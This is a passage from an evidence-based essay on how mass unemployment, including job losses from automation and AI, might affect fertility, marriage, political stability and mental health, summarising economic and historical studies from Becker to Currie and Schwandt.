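Gary Becker argued that people have more children when they can afford more, but that much of a child's cost is the pay a parent gives up to look after it. Joblessness changes both what a couple can afford and how much pay they would give up. Suppose a man earns 40,000 a year and a woman earns 30,000. A child would cost them 8,000 a year in food, clothes and other expenses, and she would lose 15,000 a year in pay by working half time for some years. The total is 23,000 a year out of 70,000.

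If the woman loses her job and can find only one that pays 16,000, working half time costs her 8,000, and the child costs 16,000 in total out of a joint income of 56,000. The child costs less than before, but the couple is also poorer, so she might have a baby sooner or decide against one. If the man loses his job and can earn only 20,000, the child still costs 23,000, now out of 50,000. The theory therefore predicts that a man's job loss reduces births, while a woman's could raise or reduce them. But this assumes that mothers cut their hours and fathers don't. If an unemployed father looked after the child, the mother could keep her full pay and the cost would fall to 8,000.

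In Becker's account of marriage, couples gain partly by dividing the work, with one partner earning and the other running the home. They gain more when one could earn much more than the other, so there is less to gain from marrying if men's pay falls towards women's. The sociologist William Julius Wilson, who wrote about Chicago's South Side, argued instead that men without steady work are poor marriage partners whatever women earn.

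If automation halved everyone's wages, Becker's theory would predict little change in marriage, because men would still earn as much relative to women as before, while Wilson's would predict a steep fall. In the best studies, men's earnings fell both in absolute terms and relative to women's, so economists can't tell which theory the results support.

People may also judge a man against other men nearby. Watson and McLanahan found that low-income American men were less likely to be married if they lived in a rich city, and that relative income explained about half of the marriage gap between high- and low-income men. If they are right, joblessness would harm marriage less where most men were out of work than in a prosperous town.

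### Where men's jobs and pay declined

*When Work Disappears* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2019) estimates how a typical decade's rise in competition from Chinese imports affected the family lives of adults under 40, using data on 722 American local labour markets from 1990 to 2014. Because some industries employ mostly men and others mostly women, the paper also estimates what would happen if the same rise fell entirely on men's jobs or entirely on women's.

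| Outcome (level in 1990) | Typical decade of import competition | If it hit only men's jobs | If it hit only women's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–39 who are married (53%) | −1.0 points | −3.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Births per 1,000 women aged 20–39 (87) | −1.5 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
| Mothers who are unmarried (24%) | +0.5 points | +3.3 points | −2.6 points |
| Children in poverty (18%) | +0.6 points | +2.1 points | −1.1 points |

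Becker's theory predicts the opposite signs in the last two columns. Women gain less from marrying men who have lost work, but when women lose work themselves, marriage becomes more attractive and they give up less income by spending time on children. The overall rise in unmarried mothers and the fall in child poverty after women's job losses could both be due to chance.

Import competition explains only a small part of the decline in marriage. The share of young women who were married fell by about seven percentage points a decade over the period, and a typical decade's rise in import competition accounts for about one of those points.

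Young men in the affected areas also became less promising partners in ways that had little to do with pay. More men aged 18 to 25 were neither working nor studying, whereas young women who lost work mostly went back to school. Men's share of the young adult population also fell. Deaths from drugs, alcohol and HIV rose among young men relative to young women, and Autor and colleagues estimate that higher mortality explains about 14% of the fall. Prison, homelessness and moving away may explain some of the rest.

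These results suggest that marriage might increase if automation hit women's jobs first. Women hold most clerical jobs, which are among the most exposed to AI. But such an increase would be a poor measure of how well families were doing, since a woman who marries because she can no longer support herself is not obviously better off.

Robots affected families differently. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2021) compares 741 American local labour markets between 2005 and 2016, measuring exposure to robots in much the same way as the studies of robots and crime. An extra 1.9 robots per thousand workers reduced men's income by almost 6% and women's by less than 2%. Women, but not men, became more likely to be working or looking for work.

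The share of people aged 16 to 50 who were divorced rose from about 9.8% to 10.7%, and the share living with a partner outside marriage rose from 3.9% to 4.3%. The share who were married fell slightly, but that could be chance. Births stayed at about 59 a year per 1,000 women, but fewer were to married women (29 per 1,000 instead of 33) and more to unmarried women (22 instead of 19). Women under 30 accounted for more of the rise in births outside marriage, and women over 30 for most of the fall in births within it.

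The results held when Anelli and colleagues left out people who had recently moved, and the areas that later got the most robots had not shown the same trends in the 1980s. However, employment rose by about three percentage points in areas with more robots, because service jobs more than replaced the lost factory jobs. The study is therefore good evidence about the effects of falling pay for men, but it doesn't cover mass joblessness.

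The economists Kerwin Charles and Melvin Stephens found that American couples were more likely to divorce after one of them was laid off, but not after a plant closure or a disability, although these can cost a family just as much. Their explanation is that a layoff leads the other spouse to think less of the person who lost the job, while a plant closure does not reflect on the worker. If they are right, a layoff that hit everybody would break up fewer marriages than the same number of individual dismissals. It might still increase domestic violence, as layoffs did in Brazil.

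### A boom in men's wages did not bring back marriage

If men's poor prospects caused the decline in marriage, better prospects should reverse it. The economists Melissa Kearney and Riley Wilson tested this in *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility* (2017), using the American fracking boom, in which new drilling methods suddenly made oil and gas in shale rock worth extracting. Only some places had shale, and which ones did had nothing to do with local attitudes to marriage.

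For every $1,000 of new production from drilling per resident, the earnings of men without a college degree rose by about 4%, and women aged 18 to 34 had about 6 more births per 1,000. In the places with the most drilling, where production was $500 to $600 per resident in peak years, births rose by about 3%. Around 60% of the extra births were to married women, but marriage rates did not rise.

The same region-by-region comparison shows a different result for the 1970s coal boom in Appalachia, when higher pay for men led to more marriages, more births within marriage and fewer outside it. Kearney and Wilson think norms have changed since then. By 2014, more than 40% of American births were to unmarried mothers, and couples with more money no longer felt they had to marry before having a child.

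This makes me doubt that giving jobless men an income would restore marriage to its earlier level, even if joblessness caused some of the decline. Extra money may lead to more births, but the fracking money came from work, and a payment that everyone receives would not make any man a more attractive husband than his neighbour.

### When women lose their jobs

In Becker's theory, a woman's job loss might raise births, because she gives up less in wages by spending time on children. Studies of individual women in Europe mostly find that it lowers births.

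Del Bono, Weber and Winter-Ebmer's *Clash of career and family* compared women in Austria who lost their jobs when their plants closed with similar women who didn't. The closures reduced births by 5% to 10%, mainly among white-collar women. Their follow-up on white-collar women, *Fertility and Economic Instability* (2013), found that being unemployed did not in itself reduce births. Losing a job with career prospects did, and births were still lower six years later, however long the woman had been out of work. The researchers suggest that a woman who has lost her position wants to establish herself in a new one before she takes time off.

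In Finland, where the unemployment rate rose from 3% to 17% in less than four years in the early 1990s, Huttunen and Kellokumpu (2016), in *The Effect of Job Displacement on Couples' Fertility Decisions*, studied couples in which one partner lost a job in a plant closure. For every 100 women who lost their jobs, about three fewer children were born. When men lost their jobs, births did not change, even though the family lost more income. An earlier version (2012) attributes most of the effect to highly educated women. It followed couples for 11 to 13 years after the job loss, long enough for most to have had any children they had postponed, so most of the missing births were never made up.

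In Norway, a woman's job loss in a plant closure lowered a couple's chance of having a first child by 1.8 percentage points, according to PsyPost's *New study reveals how male and female job loss disrupts family planning*. In the United States, Jason Lindo found that births rose just after a husband lost his job and fell three to eight years later, leaving a small overall decline that could be due to chance.

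Men's job losses reduced births in the American import study but had no effect in the Finnish one. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the Finnish study includes only people who already had partners. In the American areas, many of the men affected were young and single, and births fell partly because fewer couples formed. Finland's benefits were also more generous, so a man's lost wages made less difference to what his family could afford.

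If the Austrian and Finnish researchers are right, women who lose a job put off having children because they expect to find another job and don't want a pregnancy to get in the way. Near-universal automation would remove this reason, since there would be no career to return to. The effect might therefore be strong while jobs are becoming scarce and disappear once almost nobody has one.

### Births postponed and births never had

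Couples who put off children during a slump may have them later, in which case the birth rate recovers and few births are lost overall. Researchers can only tell whether this happens by following the same women until the end of their childbearing years.

Currie and Schwandt (2015), in *Short and Long-Term Effects of Unemployment on Fertility*, studied how unemployment affects births in the United States, using records of about 110 million pregnancies that led to a live birth between 1975 and 2009. They grouped women by the state and year of their own birth, so a woman who moved to California for work stayed in the same group. They then compared groups that had faced different unemployment rates at the same age.

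Each extra percentage point of unemployment while women were aged 20 to 24 reduced their births over those five years by about 6 per 1,000 women. By age 40, the gap had grown to about 14 per 1,000, or 0.7% of the average of 1,916 births per 1,000 women by that age.

The gap grew because some of the women never had a first child, and so never had a second or third. One extra percentage point on the unemployment rate in their early twenties left about 5 more women in every 1,000 childless at 40 and about 5 more never married. Mothers in the data had 2.35 children on average, so the 5 extra childless women account for about 12 of the 14 missing births. Currie and Schwandt suspect that young men who start work in a recession earn less for many years, which makes them less attractive partners for women of the same age.

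The effect of unemployment on births depends heavily on a woman's age at the time. Women who faced high unemployment as teenagers had fewer babies by 25 but made up the difference later. High unemployment in their early twenties left women with fewer children in the long run, while high unemployment after 24 had no significant effect on how many they eventually had. In American payroll data, people in their early twenties are also the group whose employment in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen furthest behind. The cause of that employment gap is still disputed, and it is too early to see whether these young people will have fewer children.

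Unemployment has a similar effect on births whether researchers compare states or look at the whole country over time. An extra percentage point of unemployment goes with about 0.46 fewer births a year per 1,000 women in the state data and 0.48 fewer in the national data. Local estimates for births therefore hold up for the whole country, at least over the five American recessions in these data, whereas local estimates for crime often do not.

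### Robots and worry in Europe

In Europe, robots have had little effect on the total number of births. The evidence covers regions of Germany, France, Italy and Britain between the late 1990s and 2017, and of Czechia and Poland in later years. More robots significantly lowered total fertility (the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates) only in Italy, where 50 more robots per 10,000 workers would mean about 0.06 fewer children per woman.

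The effect of robots on births varied by region. In Germany, which uses the most robots of these countries, births fell more in industrial regions and in regions with fewer graduates. France had no clear effect overall. Births to women in their late thirties rose slightly with robot use in Czechia and Poland, as did births to women in their early forties in Britain. Researchers expected births to fall most where men held most of the factory jobs, as in the American import study. That was true in Britain, but in Germany, France and Italy births fell more where women held a larger share of factory jobs. This fits the Finnish finding that women's job losses matter more for births than men's, though neither pattern is conclusive.

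Unemployment did not rise in any of these countries as they installed robots, so the European results reflect changes in jobs more than job losses. Worry about the future could still have affected births, even among people who kept their jobs.

There is hardly any direct evidence yet on whether worry about AI is changing family plans. The closest substitute is a study of worry about robots, Costanzo's *Industrial Robots and Fertility Timing in Europe* (2021). It treats having a child as an irreversible investment whose main cost is the career a woman gives up. If she expects machines to make her work less valuable in a few years, she waits, because she will give up less by having a child then. If she expects them to make her work more valuable, she gives up less by having the child now.

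A 2017 international survey suggests that women with a middling education, who do more routine work, worry most about losing their jobs to machines. As the model predicts, first births came later in European regions that had many such women and more robots. They came earlier in regions with many women who had either very little education or a degree. A later version, *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing*, links these changes in timing to differences in childlessness among women with a middling or higher education.

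In the model, people who worry about their jobs delay children because they calculate that a child will cost less later. This is probably too simple, since many anxious people delay because they are unsure they can pay the rent. The model does suggest, though, that AI might affect a different group of women from the one robots did, because language models can do much of the work of graduates, who had least to fear from robots.

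### The 1930s and eastern Germany

Two historical falls in births happened when joblessness was far higher than in any of these studies. In the United States, births fell 15%, from about 89 per 1,000 women of childbearing age in 1929 to 76 in 1933, as unemployment rose by more than 20 percentage points. Marriages fell by about a fifth between 1929 and 1932 but recovered within two years. Divorces fell too, probably because few couples could afford two homes.

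Extrapolated to a 20-point rise in unemployment, Currie and Schwandt's national estimate implies a fall of about 15% in yearly births, almost exactly what happened in the 1930s. The match may be luck, because some of that decline would probably have happened anyway. The birth rate had already fallen by about a quarter between 1920 and 1929, when the economy was mostly growing, contraception was spreading and families were moving off farms.

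Many American women never made up for the births lost during the Depression. Those born around 1910, who were in their twenties during the slump, had about 2.3 children each. Those born in the early 1930s, who had their children during the long postwar boom, had about 3.2. The birth rate recovered because these younger women had more children.

Births fell much further in eastern Germany, which lost about a third of its jobs in the four years after reunification in 1990. Total fertility there dropped from about 1.5 children per woman to below 0.8, among the lowest peacetime rates recorded up to then for any sizeable population. Marriages fell by more than half between 1989 and 1991.

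Most of the fall in East German births came from women delaying children. East German women had usually had their first child at 22 or 23, partly because the state gave young parents priority for flats. After 1990 they began to wait until their late twenties, as western women did, and for some years very few women had a first baby. Women born around 1970, who were entering adulthood when the jobs disappeared, had about 1.5 children each, compared with about 1.8 for women born ten years earlier. So although yearly births halved, lifetime births fell by only about a sixth. Most of these women still became mothers, but had one child instead of two.

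Besides joblessness, births fell because people lost the housing rules and much of the cheap childcare that had made early motherhood easy. The west German welfare system now covered the east and protected people from the worst poverty, which makes it easier to separate the effect of job loss from that of poverty. A study by Bhaumik and Nugent, cited by Costanzo, found that the risk of losing a job made women less likely to have a child, while financial risks did not. If that is right, an income guarantee would not have prevented all of the fall.

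### Would births collapse?

Forecasts that mass automation would cause births to collapse have only modest support in the data. They usually assume that people need work to have families. If unemployment were 20 percentage points higher for the whole time that a generation of women was aged 20 to 24, they would have about 284 fewer births per 1,000 women at Currie and Schwandt's rate, reducing their average from 1.9 children to about 1.6. The share who never had a child would rise from 18% to about 29%.

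Birth rates have fallen a long way in some rich countries without a lasting rise in unemployment. The US rate fell from about 2.1 children per woman in 2007 to about 1.6 in 2024, when unemployment was only about 4%. Some of those births may only be delayed, so the number of children women have over their lifetimes will probably fall by less. Finland's rate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 between 2010 and 2019, while its unemployment rate also fell. South Korea had about 0.75 children per woman in 2024, despite having one of the lowest unemployment rates in the rich world. Anyone who expects automation to make births collapse has to explain why birth rates are already so low in countries where almost everyone who wants a job has one.

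South Africa, where about a third of the labour force is unemployed, has well over two children per woman. This doesn't show that joblessness raises births, since poorer countries have more children for many reasons. But the country does fit the American pattern on marriage, which has become uncommon among Black South Africans, partly because many young men can't afford the customary payment to the bride's family. Only about a third of children live with both parents, although apartheid, which kept workers apart from their families, is also a cause. Decades of mass unemployment seem to have done more to move childbearing outside marriage than to prevent it.

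An income guarantee could raise or lower births. For the couple in the example, a guarantee that kept their income near 70,000 while neither had a job would reduce the cost of a child from 23,000 to 8,000, because neither would have pay to give up. By this reasoning, people with secure incomes and no work would have more children than people with jobs.

Some evidence suggests that the effect of joblessness on births depends partly on money. Rajeev Dehejia and Adriana Lleras-Muney found that in US recessions, less-educated white women, who could usually manage for a while without a wage, tended to have more babies, while poorer Black women tended to put off having them. The Appalachian coal boom raised incomes by about 6% and the number of children women eventually had by about 3%. If losing income reduces births in the same proportion, a permanent 20% loss would mean about 10% fewer children,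 and an income guarantee that replaced most of the loss would prevent most of that fall.

The evidence against it is mainly European. A review of many studies by Alderotti and colleagues found that women in the Nordic countries and southern Europe no longer use a spell of unemployment to have children. In Finland, families that lost a man's wage had as many children as before, so lack of money does not seem to have held couples back. If women there had fewer children to protect their careers, an income guarantee would not help them while some careers remained, and might not be needed once none did.

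Most of the reduction in births in Currie and Schwandt's data came from women who stayed childless, often without marrying. An income guarantee would pay for a child but would not help people meet a partner to have one with. Many people meet their partners at work or through friends they made there, and the unemployed men of Marienthal withdrew from the clubs and library where they might have met people instead.

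Housing could also matter more than the size of the payment. If Korinek is right that land will stay scarce while software and machines get cheap, a family-sized home may take up much of a guaranteed income. A young couple who could afford everything else a baby needs might still live with their parents, as many did in Spain and Greece after 2008.

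## Does mass unemployment destabilise politics?

Mass unemployment has sometimes helped destroy a democracy, but most democracies have survived it. The people who turned to fascism often had not lost their jobs. Germany's democracy collapsed in January 1933, a year after unemployment reached almost a third of the labour force. Spain, Greece and South Africa have kept elected governments while a quarter or more of their labour force was unemployed.

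Joblessness could lead people to riot, vote for extremists, join an armed rebellion or withdraw from public life. Withdrawal makes the other three less likely. The men of Marienthal who gave up their newspapers and party membership, for example, were unlikely to start a revolution.

### Budget cuts and unrest

Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy* (2020), studied unrest in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. They used New York Times reports to count each country's riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions. Countries averaged about 1.5 incidents a year, but fewer than 1.4 in years when government spending rose, 2.7 when it fell by more than 3% of GDP, and about 4 when it fell by 5% or more. Tax rises made little difference.

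Ponticelli and Voth estimate that unrest depended more on spending cuts than on the depth of the slump. In a country of 10 million people whose economy is shrinking by 2%, increasing the cuts from 1% to 10% of GDP raises the expected number of incidents from about 0.1 to 0.7 a year. If the economy instead shrinks by 10% and the cuts stay at 1%, the number rises to less than 0.3. When they also controlled for changes in unemployment, which they could do for the years after 1970, cuts had about the same effect.

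Governments tend to cut spending in bad times, when people may be angry anyway. Ponticelli and Voth therefore looked at cuts that governments made partly because their neighbours had recently done the same. These cuts also led to unrest, and the estimated effect was about ten times as large as in the simple comparison. They explain the larger estimate by arguing that governments avoid cuts when they expect unrest, which hides part of the effect in the simple comparison. That may be right, but the tenfold gap between the two estimates makes the exact size of the effect unreliable.

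Most of the extra incidents were riots, demonstrations and strikes, and the link appeared only in democracies. Automation could push a democratic government that still relied on wage taxes to cut spending, and benefits might be the easiest thing to cut.

### Machine-breaking in 1830

In the early nineteenth century, English farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain out of its husks by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much grain. From August 1830, labourers rioted more than 3,000 times across 45 counties, burning farm property and smashing machines in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing.

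In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already restless, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes with different soils. Early machines paid off only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soil. Parishes with heavy clay had about half as many machines and fewer riots, although they had been no calmer before 1830.

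Machines led to more riots where labourers had few other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half, presumably because people could leave for a job in town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or some sheep. Under near-universal automation, workers would be more like labourers in the remote parishes, because there would be no town with jobs to move to.

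These riots began without mass unemployment. In 1834, winter unemployment was 7.6% in places with machines and 5.5% elsewhere. Many labourers had lost winter pay, and there had also been a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. According to Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, output per worker in England rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 but real wages by only 14%, while the share of income going to profits doubled. The riots are therefore a better guide to abundance without wages than the events of the 1930s, when output was falling.

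The riots fell far short of a revolution. About 86% of parishes had no riot, and the army restored order. The courts passed 252 death sentences, but the government carried out only 19. A 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that farmers and inventors in the affected areas were slower to adopt and patent new technology for decades afterwards, but the published article omits this finding.

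### Who voted for extremists in the 1930s

In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (2013), de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke examined 171 elections in 28 countries between the world wars. The average vote for parties that wanted to replace the system of government, mainly fascists and Communists, rose from less than 4% before the Depression to almost 11% after it began.

The fascist vote rose after three years of poor growth but changed little after a single bad year. Where three-year growth was about 13 percentage points lower, the fascist share of the vote was typically 1.75 points higher. In Germany, three-year growth fell from plus 18% in 1928 to minus 16% in 1932, which on this estimate would have added about 5 points to the far-right vote. The actual increase was between 19 and 40 points, depending on which parties count as far right. The slump therefore accounts for only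 part of Hitler's rise, even if its effect was larger in new democracies like Germany.

The rise in the fascist vote after 1929 depended heavily on a country's history. It was less than 1.5 percentage points in countries that had been democracies before 1914. Excluding Germany, it was more than 8 points in countries that had lost the First World War, compared with 2.5 in countries that had not. The Communist vote did not depend on economic growth, perhaps because Communist parties were refusing to work with other left-wing parties while fascists promised to act on the economy.

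De Bromhead and colleagues measured output rather than unemployment, so their results may make a country with strong growth but collapsing wages seem more politically stable than it is.

Germany is the best place to see how the unemployed voted. Because ballots were secret, *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) estimates their votes from the results in 681 districts and the occupations of the people who lived there. Suppose a district had 1,000 voters, of whom 300 were unemployed, and 800 people voted Nazi. Only 200 people voted some other way, so at least 100 of the unemployed must have voted Nazi. In most districts the possible range is much wider, and the paper has to use a statistical model to narrow it, which makes the estimates uncertain.

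The unemployed were less likely than the average voter to vote Nazi. They leaned towards the Communists and, in Protestant areas, also towards the Social Democrats. The Nazis' strongest support came from people whom the slump had made poorer but who ran little risk of unemployment, such as shopkeepers, small farmers, domestic servants and relatives helping in a family business. About 44% of Protestants voted Nazi, compared with 16% of Catholics. *Climate of Hate*, a study of the far right in Germany, however, mentions research in which the unemployed tended to vote for the Nazis as well as the Communists in 1932.

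Budget cuts also helped the Nazis. Between 1930 and 1932, Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut spending and raised taxes by decree. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) compares cities that relied more on money from the national government with cities that relied less on it, since the same national cut hurt the first group more. Nazi votes rose more where austerity was harsher, even between neighbouring districts on either side of a state border. Places where health spending had fallen further had higher death rates and larger Nazi gains.

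It is less clear whose votes the cuts changed. The researchers' VoxEU column, *Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis*, attributes most of the shift to supporters of Brüning's Centre Party. This is hard to reconcile with King and colleagues' estimate that at least 90% of people in Catholic districts who backed the centre or left in 1930 did so again in July 1932. In both accounts, the unemployed turned mainly to the Communists, while people slightly better off, who had more to lose from cuts and taxes, favoured the Nazis.

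Unemployed voters still helped to make Germany ungovernable. After July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held a majority in parliament, so no democratic coalition could pass laws. In an automated economy, the equivalent of the German shopkeepers might be people who still had a business or a job but had lost many customers and expected to pay to support everyone else.

### Robots and the radical right

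Recent studies of automation and voting deal with smaller shocks in established democracies. Frey and colleagues found that the Republican share of the vote rose more between 2012 and 2016 in American areas where robot exposure had increased more, even after they controlled for trade, offshoring and the make-up of the population. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if robot exposure had not risen in the years just before the election. Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018) reports that she would then have won the electoral college by 278 votes to 260. But Donald Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a small effect was enough to change the result, and many other factors could also have changed it.

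Comparing areas can miss the fact that automation helps some people in a town and hurts others. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore estimated each person's exposure. They considered which occupations a similar person would probably have had before robots spread, how easily machines could do that work, and how fast the country was adopting robots. A middle-aged man with little schooling in a car-making region would score high even if he now drove a taxi. They found that, in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, more exposed people were more likely to support the radical right. The link held after they allowed for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and worries about status.

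Workers hurt by automation could as easily turn left, as unemployed Germans did. Stanig, quoted in PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, suspects that workers hurt by automation moved right partly because trade unions had declined, though the researchers had yet to test this.

Slumps after 2008 helped the left in Greece and Spain. In Greece, the governing socialist party fell from 44% of the vote in 2009 to 13% in May 2012, and the radical left won power in 2015. The neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn rose from almost nothing to about 7%. In Spain, the new left-wing protest party Podemos and its allies won about 21% in 2015. The radical right broke through there only in 2019, after unemployment had fallen to about 14%. Voters in both countries punished the parties that had governed, but they did so through elections and accepted the results. Their support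 for radical parties was much less dangerous to democracy than support for a party that intends to abolish elections would be.

### Withdrawal from public life

Many people respond to losing work by giving up on politics. *We Were The Robots* (2019), by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, found that Europeans more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. Someone who feels this way might vote for an outsider or not vote at all.

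Turnout in Greece fell from about 71% in 2009 to 57% in September 2015, but unemployment was not the only thing that had changed. A bailout agreement had also left the parties with little room to differ. In South Africa, turnout among registered voters fell from 89% in 1999 to 59% in 2024, during decades of mass unemployment. The same party governed throughout and lost its majority only in 2024.

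South Africa also shows that political withdrawal and violence can coexist. Protests over water, electricity and housing are common there, and in July 2021 more than 350 people died in riots and looting that began after the jailing of the former president Jacob Zuma. Unemployment probably helps to explain how a protest by one politician's supporters turned into mass looting, though it did not start the riots. The state survived, and elections went ahead that November.

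### Does work keep men out of rebellions?

*Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), by Eli Berman, Michael Callen, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro, used surveys and records of attacks to study unemployment and insurgency in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines. Insurgents attacked government and allied forces less often in areas with higher unemployment. Unemployment had no clear link to attacks that killed civilians. The first result contradicts the common theory that men with jobs are too busy, or have too much to lose, to join an insurgency. Armies and aid agencies have spent heavily on job programmes because of this theory.

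This does not show that unemployment prevents rebellion. Checkpoints and raids may reduce attacks while also stopping people from getting to work, which would make unemployment higher where violence is lower. Poor people may also be more willing to sell information about insurgents to the government. Still, the study is good evidence against assuming that an area's unemployment predicts its level of violence.

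Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan studied about 1,100 men in Liberia, many of them former fighters, who made a living from illegal mining, logging and similar work. A charity offered randomly chosen men a course in farming, with counselling, followed by tools and supplies to start a farm. Fourteen months after the course, the men who had taken it earned somewhat more than the others and spent about a fifth less time on illegal work, though most had not given it up. They also showed less interest in fighting when war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire and recruiters came looking for men.

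Because of a supply problem, some of the men had not received all their equipment and were expecting a cash payment instead. These men cut back most on illegal work and on contact with recruiters. Training without any capital seemed to do little. The most likely explanation is that men stay out of wars when they expect future money that they would lose by leaving. If so, a regular payment could deter recruitment as well as a job does, at least if men lost it when they went to fight. However, the trial involved modest sums in a very poor country, and the men could still find work.

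Higher national income can make violence worse. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that violence in Colombia rose in coffee-growing regions when coffee prices fell, and in oil regions when oil prices rose. Many people in the coffee regions depended on wages from the harvest. Oil needs few workers, so a higher price did little for local wages but gave armed groups more to fight over. An economy in which machines produced most of the income would resemble the oil regions more than the coffee ones.

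### Political power without work

Some writers on AI expect mass unemployment to leave people too weak to make demands, rather than to cause unrest. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a fully automated economy with states that live on oil revenue. Governments that depend less on their people for money have less reason to educate them or listen to them.

Strikes show how automation could weaken people's power. If a factory earns 1,000 a day and needs all its workers, a strike costs the owner 1,000 a day, so it is worth paying a good deal to end it. If machines do 95% of the work, a strike costs the owner about 50 a day, and if they do all of it, there is nobody to go on strike. A government that no longer needed soldiers or taxes on wages would likewise have less to fear from its citizens. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that Western elites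 extended the vote largely to prevent revolution. If they are right, voting rights might not be secure once citizens no longer posed that threat.

People can have political influence without working. Pensioners cannot strike, and most pay little tax on wages, yet they do well in many rich democracies. Britain has guaranteed since 2011 that the state pension will normally rise each year by at least as much as prices or average earnings, while it froze most benefits for working-age people from 2016 to 2020. Older people vote at higher rates than younger ones, and governments respond to that. If most adults stopped working, they would be a majority of voters, so they would gain electoral power even as they lost the power to strike.

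Pensioners have political advantages that the permanently unemployed might lack. Most people think pensioners have earned their pensions. Nearly everyone expects to be old one day, and many workers have parents who would need their help if pensions fell. Unemployed people have had none of these advantages, and they vote less. Even so, governments short of money can cut pensions, as Greece did repeatedly after 2010 despite having one of the oldest populations in Europe.

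The history of oil states suggests that it matters whether democracy came before the oil. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil, and its citizens still control what happens to the money. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but hardly any say in government. In interwar elections, long-established democracies were also much more resistant to fascism. A country that had strong elections when its jobs disappeared would have a good chance of remaining democratic, although no democracy has yet faced a government that could manage without its people's labour.

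Unemployed people cannot strike, but they can still riot. General strikes made up only about 13% of the incidents of unrest that Ponticelli and Voth counted, far fewer than riots or demonstrations. Riots can also bring concessions. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck argue that fear after the 1830 riots helped pass the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to many middle-class men. South Africa's government let its monthly payment to unemployed adults lapse in April 2021, then announced its return less than two weeks after the July riots.

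Concessions won by rioting are unreliable. The English farm labourers who rioted did not get the vote in 1832, and two years later Parliament made poor relief much harsher. Riots also depend on the police and army being unable or unwilling to stop them, and automated surveillance and weapons could make that less likely.

### Hostility to AI in 2026

AI has not caused mass unemployment, but it has already become unpopular. In *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis* (2026), the journalist Joe Wilkins cites a survey in which seven in ten Americans said AI would make it harder to find work. He also reports widespread anger at data centres and says a surprising number of workers admit to sabotaging their employer's AI. A 20-year-old firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

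Most Americans were already worried about machines taking jobs five years before ChatGPT. Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 72% of Americans were worried about computers and robots doing more human jobs, and 85% favoured limiting machines to dangerous work. For most people, these views led to nothing more drastic than voting.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, argues that AI is creating conditions that have led to political violence in the past. According to Wilkins, people are angry not only about jobs but also about surveillance, public money for technology firms, and data centres that companies build in small towns without residents' consent. As company heads hire more guards, Veilleux-Lepage expects attackers to choose easier targets, such as researchers on open campuses, electricity substations and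 the local politicians who approved a data centre.

This prediction about whom attackers would choose is reasonable, but it does not cover how many attackers there would be. Terrorism needs only a handful of people, so it could increase without any change in how the public behaves. A wave of riots or of votes for extremists needs many people with a shared grievance. The labourers of 1830 had already lost their winter wages when they began to break machines, whereas most of the Americans in these surveys still have their jobs.

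## Is the harm from lost income or from lost work?

Losing a job takes away both pay and work, and few studies of crime, marriage or politics can separate their effects. If joblessness harms people mainly by making them poor, a rich automated economy could prevent most of the harm by paying everyone. If people need something that only a job provides, payments would keep them housed and fed but leave many of them unwell. Unemployment might also hurt because other people look down on the unemployed, in which case the harm could fade once hardly anyone worked.

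### What a job gives besides pay

Marie Jahoda, one of the Marienthal researchers, later developed a theory of why work matters. In her theory, a job's manifest function, the one people are aware of, is to earn them money. Its five latent functions, which people benefit from without seeking them, are to structure the day, bring contact with people outside the family, provide a shared purpose, confer a recognised status and keep people active. According to *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023), Jahoda believed people need all five to stay mentally well. Hobbies and volunteering supply some of them, but Jahoda thought people tend to be idle unless someone else sets them goals.

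The psychologist David Fryer argued that poverty causes most of the harm. People who can't afford the bus fare or be sure of next month's rent can't plan, and they lose control over their lives. On this view, most unemployed people would organise their days well if they had the money. The evidence from Marienthal fits both accounts. Its people were very poor, but poverty does not easily explain why they made less use of a free library.

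Surveys also support both explanations. *The Benefits of Work* (Aitken, Cannon and colleagues, 2023) combined studies covering 69,723 people. Employed people had more money and more of all five latent benefits, and each benefit was associated with less distress and more satisfaction with life. Money was linked especially strongly to satisfaction. *Which theory is best?* compared explanations for why unemployment damages health and found stronger links to health for lack of money and lack of control than for lack of the latent benefits.

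These are correlations, and depression may make people see friends less and worry more about money. Even if money and the five latent functions do affect mental health, they accounted for only 19% of the differences in it among people in the studies that Paul and colleagues combined.

### Illness and early death

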